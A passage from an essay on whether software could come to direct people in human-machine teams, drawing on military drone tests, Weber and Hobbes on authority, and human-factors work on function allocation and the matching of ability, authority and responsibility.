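# Could machines come to direct people? Authority in human-machine teams

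## The question and what is needed to follow it

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines whose actions depend on one another as they work on a shared task. Such teams work in healthcare, manufacturing, emergency response and the armed forces. Researchers have studied them for decades, nearly always assuming that a person gives the orders. Software could in principle give the orders instead, setting goals and tasks for people to carry out. Military examples show the two arrangements most clearly.

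On October 21, 2025, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat American fighter, used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger combat drone in flight above a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, said the pilot sent directions to the drone through a cockpit interface. In a later test, which SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* dates to February 2026, an F-22 pilot ordered a drone to fly combat air patrols and engage simulated threats.

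In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) imagine a future infantry squad in mixed-reality headsets, based on equipment that the US Army was developing at the time. Software would combine feeds from drones, satellites and helmet cameras, mark figures or vehicles as threats and set the next objective, and the soldiers would go there. Like the pilot, they would work from a screen, but they would take instructions from the machine instead of giving them. For a case closer to practice, Sparrow and Henschke cite a 2022 press report that Ukraine's armed forces had moved towards letting a computer allocate targets for guns that people still tow, emplace and load.

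The contrast raises three questions. Could machines come to direct people, meaning that they tell people what to do and people normally do it? Would that be authority, meaning a recognised right to give instructions, or only influence, like that of a weather forecast over a fishing fleet? Could the people who let it happen stop it? Answering one question does not answer the others. A courier may follow an app's route all day without believing that the app has a right to give him orders. A company may have full legal rights to switch off its scheduling software but no one left who can draw up a rota.

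### Teams, tools and autonomous systems

The standard definition of a human-AI team is broad. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of American researchers adopts the definition "one or more people and one or more AI systems" that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The key requirement is interdependence. The chapter "Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models" notes that an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these remain tools because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding of the task. To belong to a team, an AI system has to work interdependently with the other members and have some independence in how it carries out its part.

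The same chapter does not count people as a team if each reports separately to a superior officer and receives separate orders. By that standard, a dispatch program that sends fifty drivers on fifty unrelated trips directs them but is not on a team with them. Sparrow and Henschke use the word more loosely and count truck drivers under algorithmic dispatch as members of a human-machine team. The looser usage is more practical here because the strict one would exclude some of the clearest cases of software telling people what to do.

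Team members need not be human or resemble humans. After a condominium block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, military and police personnel searched the site alongside trained dogs and drones, which did not have to search the way a person would. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman nevertheless objects to calling software a "teammate". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances" because they make it clearer that the software serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. The National Academies committee kept the team metaphor but said it does not make people and AI systems equal in capability, responsibility or authority.

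The National Academies committee treats a team's control structure as dependent on the mission or task and independent of the team concept, so who leads a team is a separate question from who belongs to it. The committee reports general agreement among researchers that a human should be in charge, both because people are legally and morally accountable for what they do and because they work better when they are closely engaged. In the next chapter, it calls for research on AI that would help manage teams by assembling them, swapping members in and out, prioritising messages and alerting the team when goals conflict. This is compatible with the view that people should lead, but a program that decides who joins a team and whose message comes first would still do a good part of a human team leader's job.

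An autonomous system differs from a tool in how much it can do without a person. In the National Academies glossary, automation covers any device that performs its functions without continuous input from an operator, often by following fixed rules. Autonomy extends to systems that can respond to situations their designers neither programmed nor anticipated. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction between automation, which depends on external control, and autonomous systems, which operate by themselves and adapt to unforeseen events.

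Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and always concerns a particular action, so it is useful to ask "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". A soldier who may fire only when ordered has little autonomy over firing. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy over that act. The degree of autonomy does not determine who directs whom. A torpedo that finds its own target directs nobody, while a simple rota program with almost no autonomy can direct a thousand people to start work at six in the morning.

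The official vocabulary for weapons is narrower. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or particular groups of targets, that its operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

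Owners often let a weapon do less on its own than it can. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. They can recognise and track targets by themselves and could plausibly count as autonomous. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in use. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon long before the current wave of AI.

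### Supervisory control and the loop

Most human-machine teams in service use supervisory control. A person sets the goals, monitors the operation, diagnoses problems and intervenes when needed, while the machine carries out the task. The F-22 pilot who orders a patrol and leaves the drone's software to fly it is a supervisor in this sense. One person can also supervise several machines, and Anduril advertises teams of drones commanded by a single human operator.

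Engineers know the term "supervisory control" from work that Thomas Sheridan and colleagues published in the 1970s, but Roethlisberger and Dickson used it in 1934 to describe how work was divided among the people on a production team. The term thus described a relation between people before it described one between a person and a machine. The structure of this relation doesn't fix which party supervises, so software can set the goal, monitor progress and step in when something goes wrong, while a person does the work.

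A machine with a human *in the loop* acts only after a person approves, while one with a human *on the loop* acts on its own and a person may step in. The American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, a fast-firing gun under radar and computer control, has a human in the loop. It can engage and destroy targets unsupervised, but according to Sparrow and Henschke, doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement so that the gun does not fire on friendly forces. New Atlas describes the F-22 pilot of October 2025 as on the loop, supervising and able to intervene if necessary.

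A person's role can also vary by function. When the US Air Force test-fired an AIM-120 missile from a YFQ-44A drone at a digital target in July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command stressed that the service had retained human oversight of weapon release, whatever the drone's software did in flight.

"On the loop" has at least two meanings, so a promise to keep a human on the loop doesn't specify what that person will be able to prevent. The Department of Defense has a category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The National Academies committee uses "on-the-loop control" for systems that work too fast, or in too great a volume, for people to follow. It doesn't expect anyone to catch an error before it happens, and people may only be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour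 afterwards. A supervisor in the committee's sense may therefore only be able to prevent a repetition, while one in the Pentagon's sense can prevent serious harm.

American policy also does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite such a requirement (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that the definition should cover the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides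 when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force.

That proposal comes close to identifying a limitation of the loop vocabulary. Both phrases measure only how much control a person has over what a machine does, so they leave out any control the machine has over what the person does. The soldier in the headset is in the loop for every shot because he pulls the trigger himself, but software may have directed him to walk to that street and aim at that window.

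### Centaurs and minotaurs

The two arrangements are named after mythical creatures. A centaur has a human head and torso on the body of a horse, and in a centaur team people lead and machines carry out their decisions. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, brought the image into military debate in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), where he used "centaur warfighting" for teams that draw on the particular strengths of people and machines. The name comes from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a program play as partners.

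A minotaur has the head of a bull on the body of a man. In a minotaur team, Sparrow and Henschke write, humans work "under the control, supervision, or command" of artificial intelligence. They were the first to apply the image to the military, when they replied to Scharre and argued that armed forces will move towards such teams.

Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. If an AI system led an infantry squad and a human officer commanded the AI system, the squad alone would be a minotaur, but the larger unit that includes the officer would be a centaur. Sparrow gave a civilian example in the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast conversation with Scharre. A passenger in a robot taxi would tell a machine where to go, whereas today's Uber driver goes where an algorithm sends him, though people run the company in both cases. Humans can therefore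 remain in charge of an organisation even when machines direct most of the people working in it.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal in steps and operates other software to do so. By late 2026 agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and one agent can divide a job among many others and assemble the results. An agent with access to an email account, a calendar and a payment service can also write to people, schedule their work and pay them for it, all without a robot body. Military suppliers have similar plans. Scale AI, an American company, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for agents that "plan, test, and execute" actions of several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall under the Pentagon's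 definitions of autonomy, and AI has already automated or advised on parts of the work before and after someone aims and fires a weapon in the war in Iran. Outside the armed forces, software already assigns shifts and routes, and an agent can send a worker a task, a deadline and a fee in the same form as a human manager would.

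## Direction, control, command and authority told apart

People say that a satellite navigator and a sergeant both "tell" them to turn left, though a soldier cannot safely ignore a sergeant the way a driver can ignore a navigator. Thomas Hobbes had already complained in the seventeenth century, in *Leviathan*, that people confuse counsel with command because both use the imperative. "Do this" can be a recommendation or an order, and he thought one has to consider who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion to know which it is.

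### Six terms

*Influence* is any effect on what someone does. A rise in diesel prices influences how far a trucker drives, but it is not advice, because nobody has recommended anything.

*Advice* is a recommendation that leaves the decision with the person who receives it. If a doctor recommends that a patient give up smoking, and the patient thinks it over and keeps smoking, the doctor has advised him but not directed him.

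*Direction* means telling someone what to do in a way that normally determines what they do. A museum guide says "this way" and twenty visitors follow. She directs them without controlling them, because she cannot stop anyone from leaving for the café.

*Control* is the power to determine or change what a person or system does, with or without any right to do so. An armed robber controls a bank cashier. The philosopher David Owens observes in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that robbers feel no need to present themselves as entitled to the money, so they have control but lack authority. Control can also work without any instruction, by removing options. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes how Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's figure in its virtual world so that other users could not invade that person's space.

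*Authority* is the recognised right to decide or to give instructions. *Command* is the formal authority that a military organisation gives a named person over forces, with responsibility attached. A shop manager has authority over the staff rota but not command. Command can outlast control. A captain whose crew has mutinied still holds command until the navy relieves him, although nobody on board does what he says. Philosophers often use "command" more loosely, for any binding order, including a parent's or a judge's.

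### Why anyone obeys

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can, for whatever reason, carry out his will despite resistance. He found this concept too broad, since almost any quality or circumstance can give a person power. He concentrated instead on *Herrschaft*, the probability that a given group of people will obey an order with a given content. Obedience, in his sense, means acting on the order because it is an order, whatever one thinks of its merits.

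Weber lists habit, affection, material interest and ideals as reasons people obey orders, but argues that even together they are too unreliable to sustain a system of orders. Normally people also believe that whoever gives the orders has a right to give them. This belief may rest on law, tradition or charisma, which is devotion to one person's exceptional qualities.

Of the types of authority Weber describes, legal authority fits machines best. Under it, people owe obedience to an impersonal set of rules rather than to an official as an individual, and only within the limits those rules set for the office. A warehouse worker who accepts that the company may assign her tasks can accept an assignment from its software on the same ground as one from a supervisor. Weber assumed that a person would hold the office, but the worker's reason for obeying does not depend on that.

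People who follow a chess engine because it wins are calculating their own advantage and feel no duty towards it. The engine therefore lacks charismatic authority in Weber's sense, though it is a little like his charismatic leader, who has powers beyond those of ordinary people and tends to lose his following if he goes too long without success.

Weber also separates authority from market power. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel does not have authority over them for that reason alone. It would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders, claim obedience whatever the orders contained, and supervise how the banks carried them out. A delivery platform could be in either position. It has market power if it offers trips at a price and couriers take them because they can find nothing better. But if it assigns trips, expects couriers to accept them whatever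 they are, and checks that they comply, it is much closer to an employer giving orders. It makes no difference that the couriers signed up freely, because Weber counts factory discipline as authority even though workers enter the factory by contract.

In *Why Should I Obey a Machine?*, a post on CASTAC's anthropology of technology blog, a social scientist working with NASA applies Weber's question about legitimacy to automated instructions. Discussions of legitimacy usually concern states or religions, but a flight crew given conflicting instructions by a controller and a collision-warning system has to decide in seconds which one has authority, and may follow whichever instruction came first. The writer doubts that training people to obey automatically can solve the problem, because someone always has to use judgement in the moment.

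### Experts and officers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. Most theorists hold that a legitimate authority's orders are reasons to act, whatever their content, and Joseph Raz holds that they also replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. For example, a driver should keep to a limit of 55 miles an hour because the legislature set it, even if 60 would have been just as safe.

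Hobbes distinguished counsel from command in a similar way. Someone who gives counsel argues from the good of the listener, who harms only himself by ignoring it, while a command needs no reason beyond the will of the person who gives it. But if a man has promised to follow someone's advice, Hobbes added, the advice becomes a command. A contract that obliges staff to follow a scheduling tool's recommendations has much the same effect. Hobbes also observed that people with a right to command often phrase their orders as advice to make them easier to take, so a "suggested" route on a company phone may be an order.

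One can often tell expert authority from practical authority by asking what a person would do on learning that an instruction was poor. A driver who ignores the navigator after seeing that the road ahead is closed was treating it as an expert. A courier may see that the app has sent her to the farther of two identical restaurants and go there anyway because that is her job. She is treating the app, or the company behind it, as something closer to an officer, though within the hour she may treat the same phone as an expert on which route to take.

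Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that machines have mainly expert authority, meaning that people defer to software because it has knowledge or ability that they lack. This description fits shift-scheduling software badly, since workers do not follow a rota out of deference to its knowledge. Hawkins adds that organisations rarely pair a system with a person expert enough to audit its output. This makes it harder to distinguish deferring to expertise from simply obeying, because someone who can never tell when the system is wrong has no grounds to disobey it.

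Practical authority may be only de facto. In the encyclopedia's account, a state is a de facto authority if people generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, think it has a right to rule. It is legitimate if it actually has that right. Social scientists who follow Weber, however, call an authority legitimate when its subjects broadly accept it, which most political philosophers would call de facto authority. If a sociologist reported that drivers regard a dispatch program as a legitimate boss, a philosopher could accept the finding and still deny that the program has any right to their obedience.

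Some accounts of authority exclude machines from the start. In *The Nature of Authority*, Kenneth Himma (2024) argues that only personal and rationally competent beings can issue authoritative instructions, where "personal" roughly means aware of themselves and of others. He also requires a threat of some detriment for disobedience, a condition that dispatch software easily meets by withholding work. If Himma is right, a machine without self-awareness never holds authority, however many people obey it. It could still direct and control them, and they could still mistake it for an authority.

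Owens holds that a binding order is distinctive because it shifts responsibility. Suppose an officer gives a soldier a binding order to confiscate a car, and the soldier obeys. The car's owner should take his complaint to the officer. The soldier is still responsible for checking that the order was valid and for how he carries it out, and he cannot excuse an atrocity by pointing to his orders. If the officer had only asked, the two would share responsibility. It is hard to see how software could take the officer's place, because the car's owner would get no satisfaction from blaming it. Responsibility either passes through the software to some person behind it or stays with the person who obeyed.

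### Four tests of who directs whom

These distinctions lead to four questions about any person who acts on a machine's output: who sets the goal, what the person stands to lose by refusing, who can override whom in the time available, and who is accountable for the result. The table applies these questions to five machines.

| Machine | Who sets the goal | What refusal costs the person | Who can override in time | Who answers |
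|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | The driver chooses the destination; the road authority decides what the signal is for | A fine or a crash | The driver, by driving on | The driver, or the road authority if the signal is faulty |
| Satellite navigator | The driver | A few minutes | The driver | The driver |
| Chess engine advising a player | The player | Probably a worse position | The player | The player |
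| Dispatch algorithm | The company | Lost work or a penalty | The software can reassign a trip at once; a manager usually steps in later, if at all | The driver for the driving, the company for the assignment |
| AI battlefield assistant | Officers set the mission, the software the next objective | Possibly lives | The soldier, if he has time to think | Unsettled; probably an officer |

With a navigator, the driver is in charge by every test. A traffic light is a harder case because ignoring it can have serious consequences and the law requires drivers to obey it, yet nobody thinks of it as a boss. One reason is that the driver still chooses the journey. Another is the limited scope of the light's power. Lazar distinguishes scope, or how much of a person's life a power covers, from degree, or how strongly it affects them. A traffic light strongly affects one small choice, whereas a dispatch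 program may settle most of what a driver does in a ten-hour shift. It may also do the same for every other driver in the city, which would add what Lazar calls concentration.

The chess engine exposes a gap in the four tests. By all of them the player is in charge, even one who makes every move the engine recommends and so never uses the right to decide. In the U.S. Army War College podcast, Scharre said that engines have become so good that a human partner adds no value and only gets in the way. Sparrow, in the same conversation, warned against looking only for acknowledged hierarchies and said that what matters is how a system operates in practice. Of two players with the same engine, one may therefore be taking advice, because he rejects its moves whenever he dislikes them, while the other is in effect directed by it, because she never does. Telling which is which requires watching them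 play many games.

According to Owens, a chauffeur is under orders and a cab driver is not, because only the chauffeur has to accept new instructions once the journey has begun. This is true even if the passenger agrees every turn with the cab driver in advance and lets the chauffeur choose the route. A dispatch algorithm that can add a stop or change the destination in the middle of a shift makes its driver more like the chauffeur, even if the contract calls him self-employed.

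The answers differ most for the battlefield assistant. The soldier holds the weapon and can decline to fire, so formally he can override the software. But Sparrow and Henschke argue that once such systems perform well enough, a soldier who prefers his own judgement will put himself and his comrades at risk, so the danger of refusing gives the software more control than he has. They expect the law to place responsibility on a person further up the chain of command. There is then no single answer to who is in charge of the soldier, because refusal and override are matters of control, while responsibility belongs with authority, which someone else can hold. The software may control the soldier even though authority over him belongs to an officer, who has no control over that particular shot.

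### Where to draw the boundary of the team

Who sets the goal also depends on how far up the organisation one looks, as with Sparrow's Uber driver and the people who run the company. Sparrow and Henschke extend this to a hypothetical AI system that directs a nation's military as its general, since civilian leaders would presumably still set the nation's war aims.

Sparrow pointed out in the podcast that even an autonomous weapon needs a crew to refuel, repair and rearm it, and that everyone nearby has to respond to what it does in combat. He imagined a submarine mechanic who greases the engines and reloads the torpedoes while an onboard computer chooses what to attack and when. Someone on land may have set the limits of the patrol, but that would make little difference to the mechanic's daily work.

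The dispute is more than verbal, because a system can direct people even when other people direct it. A wide enough boundary will nearly always have people at the top, but a foreman also has a boss, and the workers on his shift still take orders from him. A claim about direction therefore has to name the people and the decision concerned. The algorithm directs this driver on this trip, and executives direct the algorithm on fares and on which districts to serve.

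The same tests apply to the people at the top. An executive who tells engineers to cut waiting times has set a goal, but she cannot override one assignment among many thousands before the driver sets off, and she will probably never hear of it. The human role in chess is now similar. According to Scharre, Kasparov describes it as that of a shepherd, who picks the right program for a job and no longer works with it move by move. This gives the person real control over which engine plays but almost none over its next move.

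### Whether machines only relay human orders

A sceptic could accept all this and still reply that the software directs nobody and only passes on its owners' orders. This is plainly right for a traffic light. Engineers chose the timings and could predict every change of colour, so a driver who stops at a red light is obeying the road authority. Lazar agrees that a system which applies pre-programmed rules may be only a tool, and that people are then really subject to whoever put it in place. The same is true of more complicated software as long as its designers or operators keep effective control, for example where a human dispatcher reads each assignment and can stop it.

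Lazar thinks the situation changes when a system's behaviour comes from its own learning and the system works at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control. By his rough criterion, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have acted otherwise and is not under the effective control of another agent. He does not require A to be conscious or morally responsible.

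An instruction that nobody foresaw counts as a machine's direction only if the machine selected it in response to circumstances. Suppose a firm assigned its night shifts by drawing names from a drum. No person would have chosen or foreseen who worked on Friday, but the drum would not be directing the staff, because the firm chose to leave the matter to chance and the drum does not respond to anything. A dispatch program, by contrast, selects an instruction based on where the drivers are, how the traffic is moving and what happened on earlier trips, and it would have selected another had those facts been different.

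When a general tells a colonel to take a hill and the colonel sends a platoon round by the left, the colonel gives an order of his own, whereas a messenger would only relay the general's. The general set the goal, can countermand the colonel and will have to answer for the outcome, but he did not order anyone to go left. A learned dispatch system resembles the colonel in this respect. The sceptic is right that the system's owner remains responsible, because people who delegate a decision are responsible for having delegated it, but wrong that the owner made the decision.

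The hard part of Lazar's criterion is "effective control", and his own examples support different readings of it. He calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pretty clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. But he also says companies use the refusals they build into these models to govern users, which sounds like relaying. Both descriptions can fit one product. A company that trains its model not to generate pictures of celebrities chose that rule and can drop it, but it did not choose what the model told a particular user about whether to leave her job.

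Calling software an assistant does not show that it lacks authority. The US Army document that Sparrow and Henschke cite uses the term "digital battlefield assistant", but Weber observed that rulers and their staffs often appear formally as the servants of those they rule, and that this does not disprove their authority.

The relay view is weakest where an instruction passes through several systems. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to organise a conference. The agent hands the catering to another agent, which hires a courier to collect forty boxes at five in the morning. The woman set the goal, and she may well owe the courier his fee. But she did not choose or foresee the instruction, and she won't know that anyone received it unless she reads the logs.

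## How human-factors research divides decisions between people and machines

An AI agent that hires a courier to carry boxes has decided which part of a job needs a person. Until recently, a human designer nearly always made that decision, before anyone switched the system on. Engineers use the term *function allocation* for deciding which tasks and decisions in a system go to people and which go to machines. It is one of the oldest topics in human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment.

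### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how people and machines should share the work of air navigation and traffic control. It contained a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. Humans appeared to surpass the machines of the day in six respects:

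- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines appeared to surpass humans in five:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- doing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
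- reasoning deductively, which includes computation
- doing many different things at once

Read literally, Fitts's list is a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Engineers later nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and his colleagues wanted machines that suited people, but *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes a less familiar aim. They also wanted people to perform as reliably as machines, and their remedies for human unreliability were training, design and automation.

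The American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar gun, whose crew must authorise each engagement, fits Fitts's list fairly well. The machine tracks the incoming shell, computes its path and aims, which require speed and calculation. A person judges whether the object might be a friendly aircraft. The list is out of date on one point, because it assigns detecting faint signals to humans, while the gun uses radar. Fitts's group had anticipated such changes, cautioning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

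### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function entirely to either the person or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) found this too coarse for the remotely operated underwater vehicles they studied in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. With an experimental robot arm of the period, an operator could record a routine for unscrewing a nut and then start it with one button. The arm turned and pulled until the nut came off, then returned control to the operator, so control of a single task passed between person and computer twice within a few minutes.

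Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
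7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts by itself and ignores the person.

The gun is at level 5 if its crew must approve each engagement, level 6 if the crew can only veto, and level 7 if commanders let it fire freely and report afterwards. The hardware is the same in all three cases, so the level depends on the rules of use as well as the gun. A human in the loop corresponds to level 5 or below, and a human on the loop with time to intervene corresponds roughly to level 6.

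### Four stages, rated separately

A single number for a system's level of automation doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. One system might collect and sort data with no human help but leave the choice entirely to a person, while another might do the reverse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. It rates the automation of each stage separately, from low to high.

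Designers using the model are meant to start by picking a provisional level of automation for each stage. They consider how it would affect the people involved, including their workload, their grasp of the situation, their skills and their tendency to accept the machine's output without enough checking. They then weigh how reliable the automation is and how serious a mistake would be, and adjust the levels.

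On this model, the gun is highly automated at gathering information, since radar does nearly all of it, and at analysis, since the computer works out where the shell is going. Choosing a target is partly automated, because the computer proposes one and a person approves it. Acting is highly automated, like the first two stages. Unlike "level 5" alone, the profile shows that the person approves a target the machine found, tracked and classified, and has little independent evidence on which to refuse.

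### Why critics think the division is a mistake

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that designers cannot swap people and machines task by task, because automation changes the work that remains. When a computer takes over tracking shells, the crew has the new job of deciding whether to trust a track they did not build, which requires different skills. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?"

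Parasuraman and colleagues had conceded part of this two years earlier, when they wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. They still thought that a designer could account for the changes and then choose the right level of automation. Dekker and Woods doubt that any refinement of the method would help, because people adapt to a new machine in ways that nobody can predict from a list of their strengths.

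A second criticism concerns interdependence, or how one party's actions depend on the other's. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Coactive Design* that function allocation, supervisory control and the levels of automation concentrate on how much a machine can do, or is allowed to do, alone. They borrow a comparison with music, in which a pianist may play the same notes in a solo and a duet, but in the duet she also has to listen, wait and give cues. A scale that recorded only how many of the notes she played would miss this coordination.

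Their alternative, coactive design, derives a machine's features from the ways it and people depend on each other. If an operator needs to know a robot's condition, the robot has to report it. If the operator can help the robot find its way, the navigation software has to accept outside guidance, even if the robot could manage alone. An engineer told to build a "level 5" robot knows that it must wait for approval, but not whether it should accept a hint, explain a delay or warn that it is about to get stuck. Two level 5 robots could differ in all these ways, and one might be useless as a partner.

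The levels also may not predict what operators do. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on human information processing may describe behaviour in complex systems poorly. They write of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations, and they welcome models that include teamwork and trust.

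### What the defenders say

De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list, though not the levels that came after it. They see the list as a scientific theory meant to explain how engineers in general divide work between people and machines, and they think critics have mistakenly judged it as a design method. They argue that it does well as a theory because it is simple, covers many kinds of system and captures the main regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate what machines do better. More detailed models include workload, trust or changing conditions, but many apply to one narrow situation and have been tested only in laboratories.

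They also make the practical complaint that the critics tell engineers to make people and machines cooperate without telling them whether to automate a given function. Somebody still has to decide, for example, whether a computer or a controller will work out the spacing between two aircraft. This complaint applies less to coactive design than to Dekker and Woods's proposal, because coactive design at least produces a list of features to build.

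The defence is strongest for the 1951 report as a whole. The report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. It warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of his skill in manual flying. It also described four degrees of automation, from fully automatic control to human control with better displays, more than a quarter of a century before Sheridan and Verplank. The defence is weaker for the list itself. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making one, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

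In the same 1962 article, Fitts reasoned that if psychologists fully understood how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a machine that performs it as well or better. A failure to build one would only show that the psychology was incomplete. On this view, the human half of the list records what nobody has yet mechanised. De Winter and Dodou replied that the list credits people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning and judgement, that nobody can describe mechanically. They acknowledged that machine learning had already brought inductive reasoning to computers, but in 2011 they could still say that the larger promises of artificial intelligence had not come true and that people kept track of the overall situation.

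That reply is less convincing now that AI agents divide up long tasks, which the list would have left to human judgement. Dividing up work is itself a function, so Fitts's rule of giving each function to whoever does it better applies to it too. The rule has no exception for functions that consist of telling people what to do. Taken literally, it means that software should draw up the rota if it does so better than the shift manager.

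Some researchers have moved towards a middle position. According to *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues concluded that function allocation is mainly a matter of comparing options and their trade-offs. The 2024 paper adds three factors that designers should weigh alongside who does what: trust, the design of people's jobs and the division of work among the humans.

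### Matching ability, authority, control and responsibility

None of the schemes so far specifies who is accountable for the result. Engineers and psychologists who worked on HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, tried to address this by requiring four things to match. *Ability* means having the skill and resources, including enough time, to perceive a situation, choose a response and carry it out. *Authority*, which they use more narrowly than a sociologist would, means what an actor may do within the system. *Control* means actually steering events. *Responsibility* means the duty an actor has before acting and the blame or credit it receives afterward.

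Their basic rule is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Whoever has more control should carry more responsibility. When a machine has more control, that responsibility falls on the people and organisations behind it.

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway while its owner reads, and heavy rain blocks its sensors. The car sounds a chime and immediately stops steering. The owner needs perhaps eight seconds to look up and make sense of the traffic, but the car hits a barrier after three. He had the authority to steer throughout, because he was allowed to take the wheel at any moment. But during those three seconds he had almost no ability to use that authority, and he exercised no control. If a court holds him fully responsible, it breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

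The law could repair the mismatch by moving responsibility to the manufacturer, or designers could repair it by restoring the driver's ability before they rely on it. The HAVEit team took the second approach. Their car signaled the driver to take over before it reached its limits, and it kept driving until it detected clear signs that he had done so, such as his hands on the wheel and pressure on the steering or a pedal. If he did not respond in time, the car came to a safe stop. The team deliberately accepted one mismatch by letting the driver override the car even when it intervened by itself in an emergency, because the law at the time required that.

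A NASA-led team treats such mismatches as a growing problem in aviation. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, presented by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues in 2025, defines an authority–responsibility mismatch as a case in which one agent has the authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for its outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the other, a task that the original division of work may have left out. One of their examples is electric aircraft that take off vertically, fly on wings and return to vertical flight to land. The change back can make the aircraft hard to control, so engineers have proposed an automatic hover mode, which might engage by itself below a certain speed or slow the aircraft to a chosen point. Some versions could leave the pilot with a poorer grasp of what the aircraft is doing, and so with more to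 monitor, while she remains responsible for a safe landing.

Monitoring also fails in ways that a diagram of duties would not show. Neogi and colleagues report a simulation by researchers at Pennsylvania State University of a day of drone deliveries, with five vehicles and sixty flights. The researchers gave one vehicle a failing battery that would eventually leave it unable to finish a flight, and varied when the agents checked on one another and what information each had. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly, and every form added to the agents' workload. Under pressure, agents put off monitoring past the point where it could help. Unlike a skipped delivery, which has immediate consequences, a skipped check usually goes unnoticed as long as nothing is wrong.

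Neogi and colleagues conclude, against a literal reading of Fitts, that giving a machine everything it does well may leave the person without the awareness needed to do the rest. They also point out that the 1951 report called people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. Some failures that look like human weakness come from displays and tasks that would make anyone fail.

The matching rule applies equally when a machine directs a person. If an app fixes a courier's route and deadline and then penalises her for arriving late, it breaks the rule, because she has responsibility without the authority to choose a faster road. The manager who answers for the app's assignments has the authority to change any of them but can't check them all, which also breaks the rule.

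### Who assigns the work

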